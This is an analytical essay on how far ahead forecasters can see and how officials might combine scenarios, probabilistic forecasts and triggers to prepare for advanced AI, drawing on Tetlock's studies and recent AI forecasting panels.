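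DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks the trouble is worse than conflicting reasons. An impartial altruist, in his sense, gives moral weight to all consequences, however distant. He argues that she hasn't even conceived of many of the futures that matter. If she tries to estimate an option's value with the unknown futures included, the estimate is so imprecise that she can't compare one strategy with another. DiGiovanni later restated the argument as three premises in a post also called *Cluelessness*. In outline, they are:

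1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person must have reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no such reason.
3. Because of unawareness, her understanding is that coarse for any two actions.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason, based on all the consequences, to prefer one action to another. This applies to attempts to prevent human extinction as well as to gifts to charity.

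*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that the first premise is about the ideal reasoner's verdict, which people might learn indirectly. The spectator at the chess match similarly predicted the winner without working out the moves. But she could rely on thousands of earlier games between players with known ratings. Nobody has a record of which choices turned out best after ten thousand years, so it is hard to see what the indirect evidence would be.

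The third premise is the easiest to attack in its strongest form. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply written partly as a dialogue, uses hypothetical cases to argue that the most radical readings of DiGiovanni's thesis are implausible, and asks who the "we" in his conclusion refers to. Suppose a sealed world will end in an hour whatever anyone does, and pressing a button would relieve everybody's pain until then. Somebody who knew all this would have an excellent impartial reason to press it. If cluelessness begins somewhere between that case and real decisions, DiGiovanni has to explain roughly where. But a vague boundary doesn't refute him, because real decisions about AI may fall well within the range where we are clueless.

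DiGiovanni's argument is strongest against people who justify their present actions by effects on the very distant future, and much weaker against a parent or a minister responsible for the next twenty years. Most arguments for preventing an AI disaster also appeal to the billions of people already alive, who would have the same reason to want to survive even if nobody could predict anything about the year 10,000.

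## How far ahead forecasters can see

A minister planning for the next twenty years needs some idea of how far ahead anyone can forecast. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s by asking people for probabilities and comparing them with what happened. Most of the answers could be checked within a year, but one study followed its forecasts for 25 years.

### Calibration and the Brier score

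A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. Suppose it rains on 30 of the next 100 days. Someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90 per cent on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. She says 15 per cent on the other 80, and it rains on 12. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she is much better at separating wet days from dry ones, an ability researchers call resolution.

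The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures both qualities. For a yes-or-no question it is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90 per cent scores:

- if the event happens, (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- if it does not happen, (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. The first rain forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.12. A forecaster can't expect to improve her score by exaggerating. If she believes an event is 70 per cent likely, she can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by saying 100 per cent.

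Some tournaments add the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes". This doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so the scale runs from 0 to 2.

### Forecasts of up to five years

In the study behind *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked specialists to forecast events one, three or five years away. They struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. On changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating forecasts based only on how often such events had happened in the past. Accuracy fell as the forecasts extended further ahead, faster in some regions and subjects than in others.

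Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated these results. The first study didn't show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Its main questions did not look more than five years ahead, so it also didn't show that forecasting beyond that point is futile.

The next large test covered shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five university-based teams gave probabilities for hundreds of events, mostly between a month and a year away. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the project's combined forecasts beat the official control group by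 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. Kokotajlo takes "60 per cent better" to mean a Brier score 60 per cent lower.

Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 per cent. Teams were on average 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone. Selection had the largest effect, a gain of 25 to 40 per cent. Each year the project picked out the top 2 per cent of its volunteers, called them superforecasters, and grouped them into teams. About 70 per cent kept their rank the following year, which would be very unlikely if they had only been lucky.

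These gains overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Superforecasters worked in teams and also worked harder. In the second year they averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams averaged 1.6.

Superforecasters could also see several months further ahead than ordinary forecasters. Looking 300 days ahead, they were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a larger advantage from a 2015 study, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that would not as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

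### A trial of scenario training

The tournament included a randomised trial relevant to scenario planning. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups. Three groups got no training, three got scenario training, and three got probability training. Within each set of three, members of one group worked alone, members of another could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and members of the third worked in teams.

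Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new possible futures, use decision trees, avoid predicting too much change, and check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to no more than 100 per cent. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extend existing trends, and watch for overconfidence.

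Both courses helped, and probability training helped more. The differences were statistically significant. The table averages the published scores across the three ways of working, for questions that stayed open at least a month, on the scale from 0 to 2:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

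Nearly all the benefit of scenario training came in the first week. Perhaps imagining more futures helps most when a question is new and people have little news to go on, although Mellers and colleagues did not test this. Probability training lowered the scores throughout, by 11 to 14 per cent. The project dropped the separate scenario course in the second year and later merged scenario training with probability training.

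This modestly supports using scenarios to aid forecasting. The course warned people about the error that Tetlock's earlier scenario exercises had produced and, unlike most scenario workshops, gave them a number to aim for.

Good methods didn't protect forecasters from surprises. One question, opened in September 2011, asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill somebody in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, roughly how often such events had occurred in four-month periods, and reasonably lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer with broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 (lower is better), equivalent to forecasting 15 per cent throughout, while untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31.

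### Forecasts checked after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked a few people for much longer forecasts, which he and his colleagues could score once 2022 arrived. They published the results in 2024 as a test of two opposing views. Radical sceptics think long-range political forecasting is futile because tiny accidents can change the course of history. Moderate meliorists expect some subjects, but not others, to remain partly predictable for decades, and they think people can find out which.

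Tetlock and colleagues deliberately gave the meliorists a chance by asking about things that change slowly, because nobody could be expected to name an American president 25 years in advance. Forecasters gave the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The list left out countries such as Iceland, which plainly would not build a nuclear bomb. In 1997 the forecasters also judged whether particular borders would change or regions break away.

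Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of whom counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in borders and secession. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. These three countries accounted for five of the 42 proliferation questions at 25 years, because most countries were on the lists for both years. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change.

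The scores below use the 0-to-1 scale. "Base rate" is the score of an imaginary forecaster who gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of the listed events that happened. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Years ahead | Proliferation: specialists | Proliferation: others | Proliferation: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
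|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists in proliferation forecast it better than other forecasters did. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went on to declare a bomb and 9 per cent to those that did not, while the others gave 52 and 13 per cent. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they put a country above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders.

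Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much forecasters could know about each subject. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering. A forecaster could make a good prediction by asking whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it feared for its survival, and whether allies could reassure it or enemies force it to stop. In 1997 one participant reasoned that India and Pakistan were close to declaring that they had nuclear weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away, and was right about all three. Nobody has comparably firm principles for predicting when a state will break up.

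The specialists' advantage remained when the team counted only the three countries that declared that they had a bomb. This counts against the objection that the specialists had only to follow the news and dismiss countries such as Sweden and Brazil. Luck is harder to rule out, because there is only one history to test the forecasts against.

Errors grew with time in both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation. Part of this was unavoidable, because more can happen in 25 years than in five, and the base-rate column allows for that. Proliferation specialists' error was about a third of the base rate's at ten years and about half at 25. Border forecasters' error was about two-thirds of the base rate's at five and ten years, and about seven-eighths at 25. Tetlock and colleagues also extended the curves beyond the data. They projected that soon after 50 years,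 border forecasts would be no better than answering 50 per cent to every question, while proliferation specialists would still do much better than that after a century. This projection is little more than a guess, because it is based on only three time horizons.

The researchers list many weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, and the long-range questions were a sideline, added when the chance arose. They identified specialists by asking people about their own careers. Participants had to choose from eleven probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so anyone who thought an event had a 3 per cent chance had to put zero. As a result, 65 per cent of answers were zeros. Participants also worked fast, at about one country a minute. The researchers had picked unusually predictable subjects in a fairly calm period.

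The study refutes the claim that long-range forecasting is always impossible. But specialists had an advantage in only one of the two subjects it covered, so it gives no reason to expect success on a new subject.

### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters of AI have a much shorter record. The best-known study of the older predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and predictions that had already failed looked much like the current ones. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates resembled non-experts', but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a misread column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed.

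Armstrong and Sotala could describe patterns in predictions of human-level AI but could not score them, because human-level AI had not arrived. For decades, predictions have clustered around "twenty years" away, whatever the state of the technology. A forecast of twenty years made today could still be right, but it is weak evidence by itself.

Answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years sooner than the one in a survey from the previous year. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against.

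The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has begun to supply some. In 2022 its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. These are the average probabilities the two groups gave to what actually happened in AI:

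| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. But better language models raised all four scores, so the forecasting errors were not independent. Anyone who misjudged how fast such models would improve would have been wrong about all four.

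The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not simply underrate new technology in general. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median specialist had expected 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's answers was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule.

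The Institute had hoped to use these scores to decide whose forecasts about 2100 to trust. It found no relation between people's accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes. So neither readers who fear AI nor those who think the danger is small can claim that the more accurate forecasters agree with them.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Late in 2025 it asked them what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the best AI system would solve. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median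 expert is substantially underestimating progress.

That conclusion fits the tournament results, but this score is based on very few problems. A reader commented on the post that the set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. By that count, the new model added two problems to those that at least one AI system could solve.

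In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, which was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. This fits oddly with the other median answer, that it would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, which means doubling roughly every seven months. Getting from 3.4 to eight hours takes only another one and a quarter doublings, but the experts allowed three or four years for it. The two medians may come from different people, and some experts may expect progress to stall. They may also have stayed too close to the figure they were shown. Tetlock and colleagues saw something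 similar in the 25-year study, where people usually raised their probabilities too little as the period grew longer.

The same survey asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. Under its strict definition, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2047 for superforecasters. The panel's low benchmark forecasts are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it's unclear by how much, because no one knows what benchmark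 score corresponds to this kind of AGI.

AI systems have also become good forecasters. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. On 1 December, however, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, though the gap was far too small to be statistically significant. Professionals also took the top four individual places.

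So far, AI systems have shown this skill on the usual short questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts consulted for the piece would not guess whether AI systems had since caught up with the average smart person on these questions.

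### Events without precedent

Forecasters have shown skill on well-defined questions with checkable answers. The AI questions were also of this kind. No machine had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad before 2025, but forecasters could look at earlier scores on similar problems and argue about the trend. A singularity would have no such history, and nobody has tested whether people can forecast an event like that. The early gradings of *AI 2027* don't test this either, because they cover revenue, benchmarks and other things that have a history.

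The 25-year study shows why a test of this sort would be hard to interpret. In 1997 Tetlock asked the same people whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. Specialists in proliferation put the chance within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the others put it at 13 per cent. No attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if one had happened by 2007. The specialists would have averaged 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower scores are better. A single event would have reversed the ranking even though both groups had reasoned in the same way as before. One outcome therefore can't show whether the true risk was 5 per cent, 13 per cent or something else, and the same will apply to forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

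AI benchmark results can surprise forecasters because the forecasts were too low, even if the growth rate is steady. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every year, but each year forecasters expect it to grow by only 50%. The results will surprise them every year. People sometimes treat such surprises as a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, but they would point to one only if AI's own work were making the doublings come faster.

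## Using forecasts to tell scenarios apart and trigger action

Forecasters do best on narrow questions that resolve within a year or so, while planners write scenarios about whole worlds that may be decades away. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining the two methods. Officials would write scenarios to cover the range of possible futures, then attach to each one a cluster of short-term questions whose answers help show whether that scenario is coming about.

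In 2020 RAND published four scenarios for China in 2050, called Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding. They range from dominance to collapse, so an American official who takes them all seriously still doesn't know what to do. Forecasters can tell her the probability that a naval skirmish will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year. But she wants to know how much China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, which fails what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who can see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, unlike "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?"

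### Clusters of questions

For the Triumphant China scenario, Scoblic and Tetlock suggest three questions. Will China control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020? Will China's economy grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023? When will China's international television network have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America?

If the forecast for the island rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the US Navy could use that immediately, but it would reveal little about 2050. Suppose an analyst gives the Triumphant China scenario a 60 per cent chance if China takes the island and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. When the forecast is 10 per cent, the scenario's probability is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20, or 24 per cent. When the forecast is 20 per cent, it rises only to 28 per cent.

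Scoblic and Tetlock therefore want analysts to watch the whole cluster of questions and make them as different from one another as possible. Suppose the Triumphant China scenario starts with a probability of 25 per cent, and three events occur that are each twice as likely in that scenario as in the others. If the events are otherwise unrelated, the odds rise from 1:3 to 8:3, a probability of 73 per cent. If all three follow from a single burst of government spending, they count as one event, and the probability rises only to 40 per cent.

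The expected answer to a question also has to differ between scenarios. China's economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2023, but this was barely evidence against Triumphant China, because growth above 10 per cent would have been surprising in any of the four scenarios. If growth above 10 per cent had a 5 per cent chance in Triumphant China and a 1 per cent chance in the others, growth of 10 per cent or less would lower the probability of Triumphant China only from 25 to 24 per cent.

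American intelligence agencies have used something similar since the early 1960s, when they began listing actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might come before an attack. Scoblic and Tetlock see two problems with such lists. Analysts who have imagined an attack tend to find evidence of one, and people are bad at recognising which events matter. A study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of the events they reported.

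Precise questions leave less room for wishful interpretation, and analysts can include some whose answers could count against a scenario. The largest advantage is that a forecast can change before the event happens. Axios' *A new science of prediction* gives the example of a company planning for Covid-19 in October 2020. If forecasters doubted that a vaccine could be distributed by the following spring, the company could start preparing for a long pandemic immediately.

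Asking varied questions helps less when nobody recognizes that a development is important. Axios points out that journalists ignored the 2012 paper on CRISPR, the gene-editing technique that won a Nobel Prize eight years later. A team writing questions about the future of medicine that summer would probably have left out CRISPR too.

### The objection from deep uncertainty

Many scenario planners think the future is too open for probabilities and that scenarios need only be plausible. In 2021, the forecasting journal *Foresight* published six commentaries on the proposal to combine scenarios with probabilistic forecasts. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) acknowledge in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that several commentators doubted the two could be combined under deep uncertainty, because people can quantify risk but perhaps not uncertainty.

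The original article answers that scenario planning and forecasting serve different purposes. A planner can believe that nobody knows the probability of the Imploding China scenario for 2050 and still accept a forecast of next year's growth. Scoblic and Tetlock also warn against basing a decision on any one forecast, because an event's probability is a poor guide to its importance. This warning partly addresses another worry about adding probabilities to scenarios, that officials will prepare only for the most likely one.

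The reply works for the short-term questions, but not for the step from those questions to the scenario. In the island example, somebody had to estimate the 60 and 20 per cent, and nobody can check them until 2050. Forecasters' record on short-term questions doesn't show how well they can judge what the answers imply about the world decades later. The objection is therefore strongest when the method is used to tell apart futures that follow an intelligence explosion, which is its most important use for singularity stories. Questions about events before an explosion, such as whether AI is speeding up AI research, are much easier to defend.

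### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

In 2026, RAND and Metaculus, which runs a large forecasting website, developed the idea into a procedure called Integrated Strategic Forecasting. Their AI example starts by asking how the AI landscape will change now that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, are sold as desktop products. That question fails the clairvoyance test, so a team has to break it into smaller ones. Metaculus's AI software generated the example's map of smaller questions. The details below are invented to show how the five steps could work for a ministry that has to decide whether to license such agents.

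1. The team agrees on the topic, the period and who will use the results. The ministry must decide by the end of 2027, so questions about 2035 are of little use to it.
2. The team writes scenarios and breaks them down. In one, agents become ordinary office tools, and in another, costly accidents make firms abandon them. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* uses the word "driver" for something that directly influences the issue, such as employers' trust in agents. A sub-driver is one part of a driver, such as security. A signal is something observable, such as reported losses. The team turns each signal into a question with a definite answer: will any company listed in London report, by 30 June 2027, a loss of more than £10 million caused by an agent on an employee's computer?
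3. The team arranges the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driver, and decides which to ask first.
4. Forecasters answer, and the team uses their probabilities and reasons to revise the scenarios. If a question resolves in a way that contradicts an important assumption, the team reconsiders the breakdown.
5. The team briefs the ministry and starts again, in time for its next planning round.

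RAND gives a military example of breaking a large question into smaller ones. Officials deciding how to position NATO forces in Poland would ask how likely Russia is to invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027. One of the smaller questions is how long Russia would need to rebuild its offensive armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ended. The answers can then be combined, but someone again has to judge how much each one matters to the larger question.

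RAND and Metaculus call the approach exploratory, and nobody appears to have tested whether officials who use it make better decisions. RAND now offers it as a service. RAND also ran its own forecasting platform from 2024 to 2026, and its archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions. Researchers could use the scores to study how accurate the crowd was, but they couldn't tell from them whether any official changed a plan because of a forecast.

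### What a warning sign is worth

In the second step, the team keeps the questions with the highest value of information, which is how much learning the answer before deciding would improve the decision on average. To calculate this for the earlier choice about preparing for AI, suppose the officials now agree that slow, fast and abrupt progress have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected scores are 68 for no preparation, 55 for full preparation and 71 for staged preparation, so they choose staged preparation.

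Suppose abrupt progress has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of cases where it happens and 10 per cent of cases where it doesn't. The chance of seeing the sign is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24 per cent. The chance of abrupt progress rises to 67 per cent if the sign appears and falls to 5 per cent if it doesn't.

| | Probability | No preparation | Full preparation | Staged preparation |
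|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 24% | 28.3 | **57.9** | 47.1 |
| No sign | 76% | **80.5** | 54.1 | 78.6 |

Officials who can wait for the sign should prepare fully if it appears and not at all if it doesn't. Their expected score is 0.24 × 57.9 + 0.76 × 80.5, or 75.1, so the sign is worth about 4.1 points. Knowing for certain which kind of progress was coming would raise the expected score to 84.5, so this fairly good sign provides less than a third of the gain that certainty would.

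A sign can be informative but have no value for a decision. If the sign appeared in only 30 per cent of abrupt cases and in 10 per cent of the others, seeing it would raise the chance of abrupt progress from 20 to 43 per cent. But staged preparation would remain the best choice whether or not the sign appeared, so there would be no reason to pay for the information.

The sign also has to appear in time to be useful. If the officials must commit before it can appear, they choose staged preparation and expect 71 points, the same as they would without the sign. If they wait anyway and find that it is too late to prepare, they are left with no preparation and an expected score of 68, which is 3 points lower.

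The sign may also come late but still in time to be useful. Officials who wait for it give up staged preparation, which has to begin early. If they start full preparation when the sign appears, it may score less than 60 under abrupt progress because they have less time to finish it. By this calculation, waiting is better than staged preparation only if the late start still scores at least 35.

These figures depend on probabilities that officials facing deep uncertainty may not have, but they may still be able to agree that a sign is worth watching for. The three planners who earlier gave different probabilities to slow, fast and abrupt progress chose three different options, yet the first sign would be worth about 1.7, 6.3 and 5.4 points to them, respectively. But they would have to agree on how often it appears before abrupt progress and how often it is a false alarm. There are no past intelligence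 explosions from which to estimate either number.

### Triggers for reassessing AGI

Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials use AGI forecasts mainly to structure scenarios and stop arguing over exact probabilities. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Agencies could likewise prepare for AGI arriving soon, because that future is plausible and serious and few of them are ready for it.

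Sarma and colleagues also want officials to set triggers for reassessing their plans. One trigger is AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, which would require planners to revise any scenario that assumed AGI was far away.

The second trigger is well chosen because it concerns the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion needs, but it isn't yet precise enough to pass the clairvoyance test. In August 2026, Claude did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research, under supervision. One official might count that research as "substantially automated", while another might count only unsupervised work. They would also have to decide whether "half" means half of the tasks, the hours or the spending, and whether it applies to one company or the whole industry. If supervised work counts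 and the share rises by as much as it did in the six months to August, Anthropic would pass the trigger in February 2027.

Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues think a model's capabilities before release should trigger security measures, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait until officials observe job losses, but the government has to build the benefit and retraining systems beforehand, because legislating and setting them up takes years.

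Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the text of this RAND review. The researchers supplied outlines, checked the drafts and verified the citations, some of which the models had invented. They found no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction, but acknowledged that different models might share blind spots. The method is somewhat awkward because the review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and three of those organisations made the models. The arguments about triggers don't rest on new data, so readers can judge them on their merits.

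### Why officials leave forecasts unused

Forecasting tournaments have produced good results for more than a decade, but governments have made little use of them. Paal reports in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that the Good Judgment Project's best forecasts beat a prediction market of American intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by about 34 per cent. The intelligence agencies still did not adopt its methods. Microsoft, Google and Goldman Sachs tried internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes, but most organisations that tried such markets gave them up.

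Money is unlikely to be the main reason forecasting isn't used more. Norway's defence research institute ran a three-year tournament with 1,375 participants for less than half the cost of one researcher's annual work. But forecasting takes time from people who are already busy, and Paal thinks this has kept many of them from using it. He also cites what Tetlock calls the trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions forecasters can answer precisely are often not the ones officials need to settle.

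Simply publishing more forecasts may not help. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* compares that approach to *Field of Dreams*, in which a farmer builds a baseball field and trusts that the players will come. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes putting forecasts into regular intelligence briefings and having reviewers check that each question is relevant to policy. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose adding forecasting to techniques analysts already use, including scenario planning. Both proposals are sensible ways to get forecasts to officials, but officials may still not know how to act on them.

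Sarma and colleagues think this is a large part of the problem. A forecast that an event has a 20 per cent chance doesn't show an official whether her actions would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, such as how forecasts of AI progress would change under different investment or diplomatic policies.

Conditional forecasts can mislead her even if they are perfectly accurate. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a frightening AI accident next year. The chance that governments sign a safety treaty is 80 per cent after an accident and 10 per cent without one. An accident also shows that the technology is dangerous, so the later risk of disaster without a treaty is 20 per cent if an accident has happened and 2 per cent if it hasn't. The treaty halves the risk in both cases.

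| | Chance of a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Risk without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (30%) | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No accident (70%) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 31% | 8.0% | 3.6% |

A forecaster asked today should put the risk of disaster at 8 per cent if governments sign the treaty and 3.6 per cent if they don't. The first figure is higher because governments mostly sign after an accident, when the danger is already high. An official could easily conclude, wrongly, that the treaty more than doubles the risk.

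She can avoid this mistake by asking for separate forecasts with and without an accident, but she can only do this for causes she has thought of. Researchers deal with causes they haven't thought of by choosing at random who gets a treatment, which works for a training course but not for a treaty between governments. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score because only one of the two conditions comes true, so if governments sign, nobody can check whether 3.6 per cent was right.

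### Gamed and ignored triggers

A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta in 2025 entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking of chatbots but released a substantially different version. Meta wanted a high score because high scores attract customers.

If a high score brought new regulation instead, companies would have a reason to keep it low. Suppose a law applied once AI had automated half of a company's research. A company at 55 per cent could require a researcher to approve each step of some projects, report 49 per cent and carry on at nearly the same speed. Outside inspectors could catch this if they had access to the company's records. A regulator could also use several measures, such as computing budgets and the pace of improvement between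 models, because several are harder to manipulate than one.

Officials can also see a trigger and do nothing. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, but Sarma and colleagues note that no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. They conclude that officials should not treat indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because people will dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response will depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

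False alarms give officials another reason to hesitate. In the warning sign example, slow or fast progress follows the sign one time in three. A minister who prepared fully and then saw slow progress would have spent a great deal with no visible benefit, and her successor might ignore the next sign even though acting on it would still be the better choice.

Leaving the response completely open is also risky, because the people who have to act may spend the available time arguing. A government could set the procedure in advance and leave the policy open. It could name the body that measures the indicator, require ministers to meet within thirty days of the trigger, and set a temporary measure, such as closer inspection of AI laboratories, that takes effect unless the ministers vote against it.
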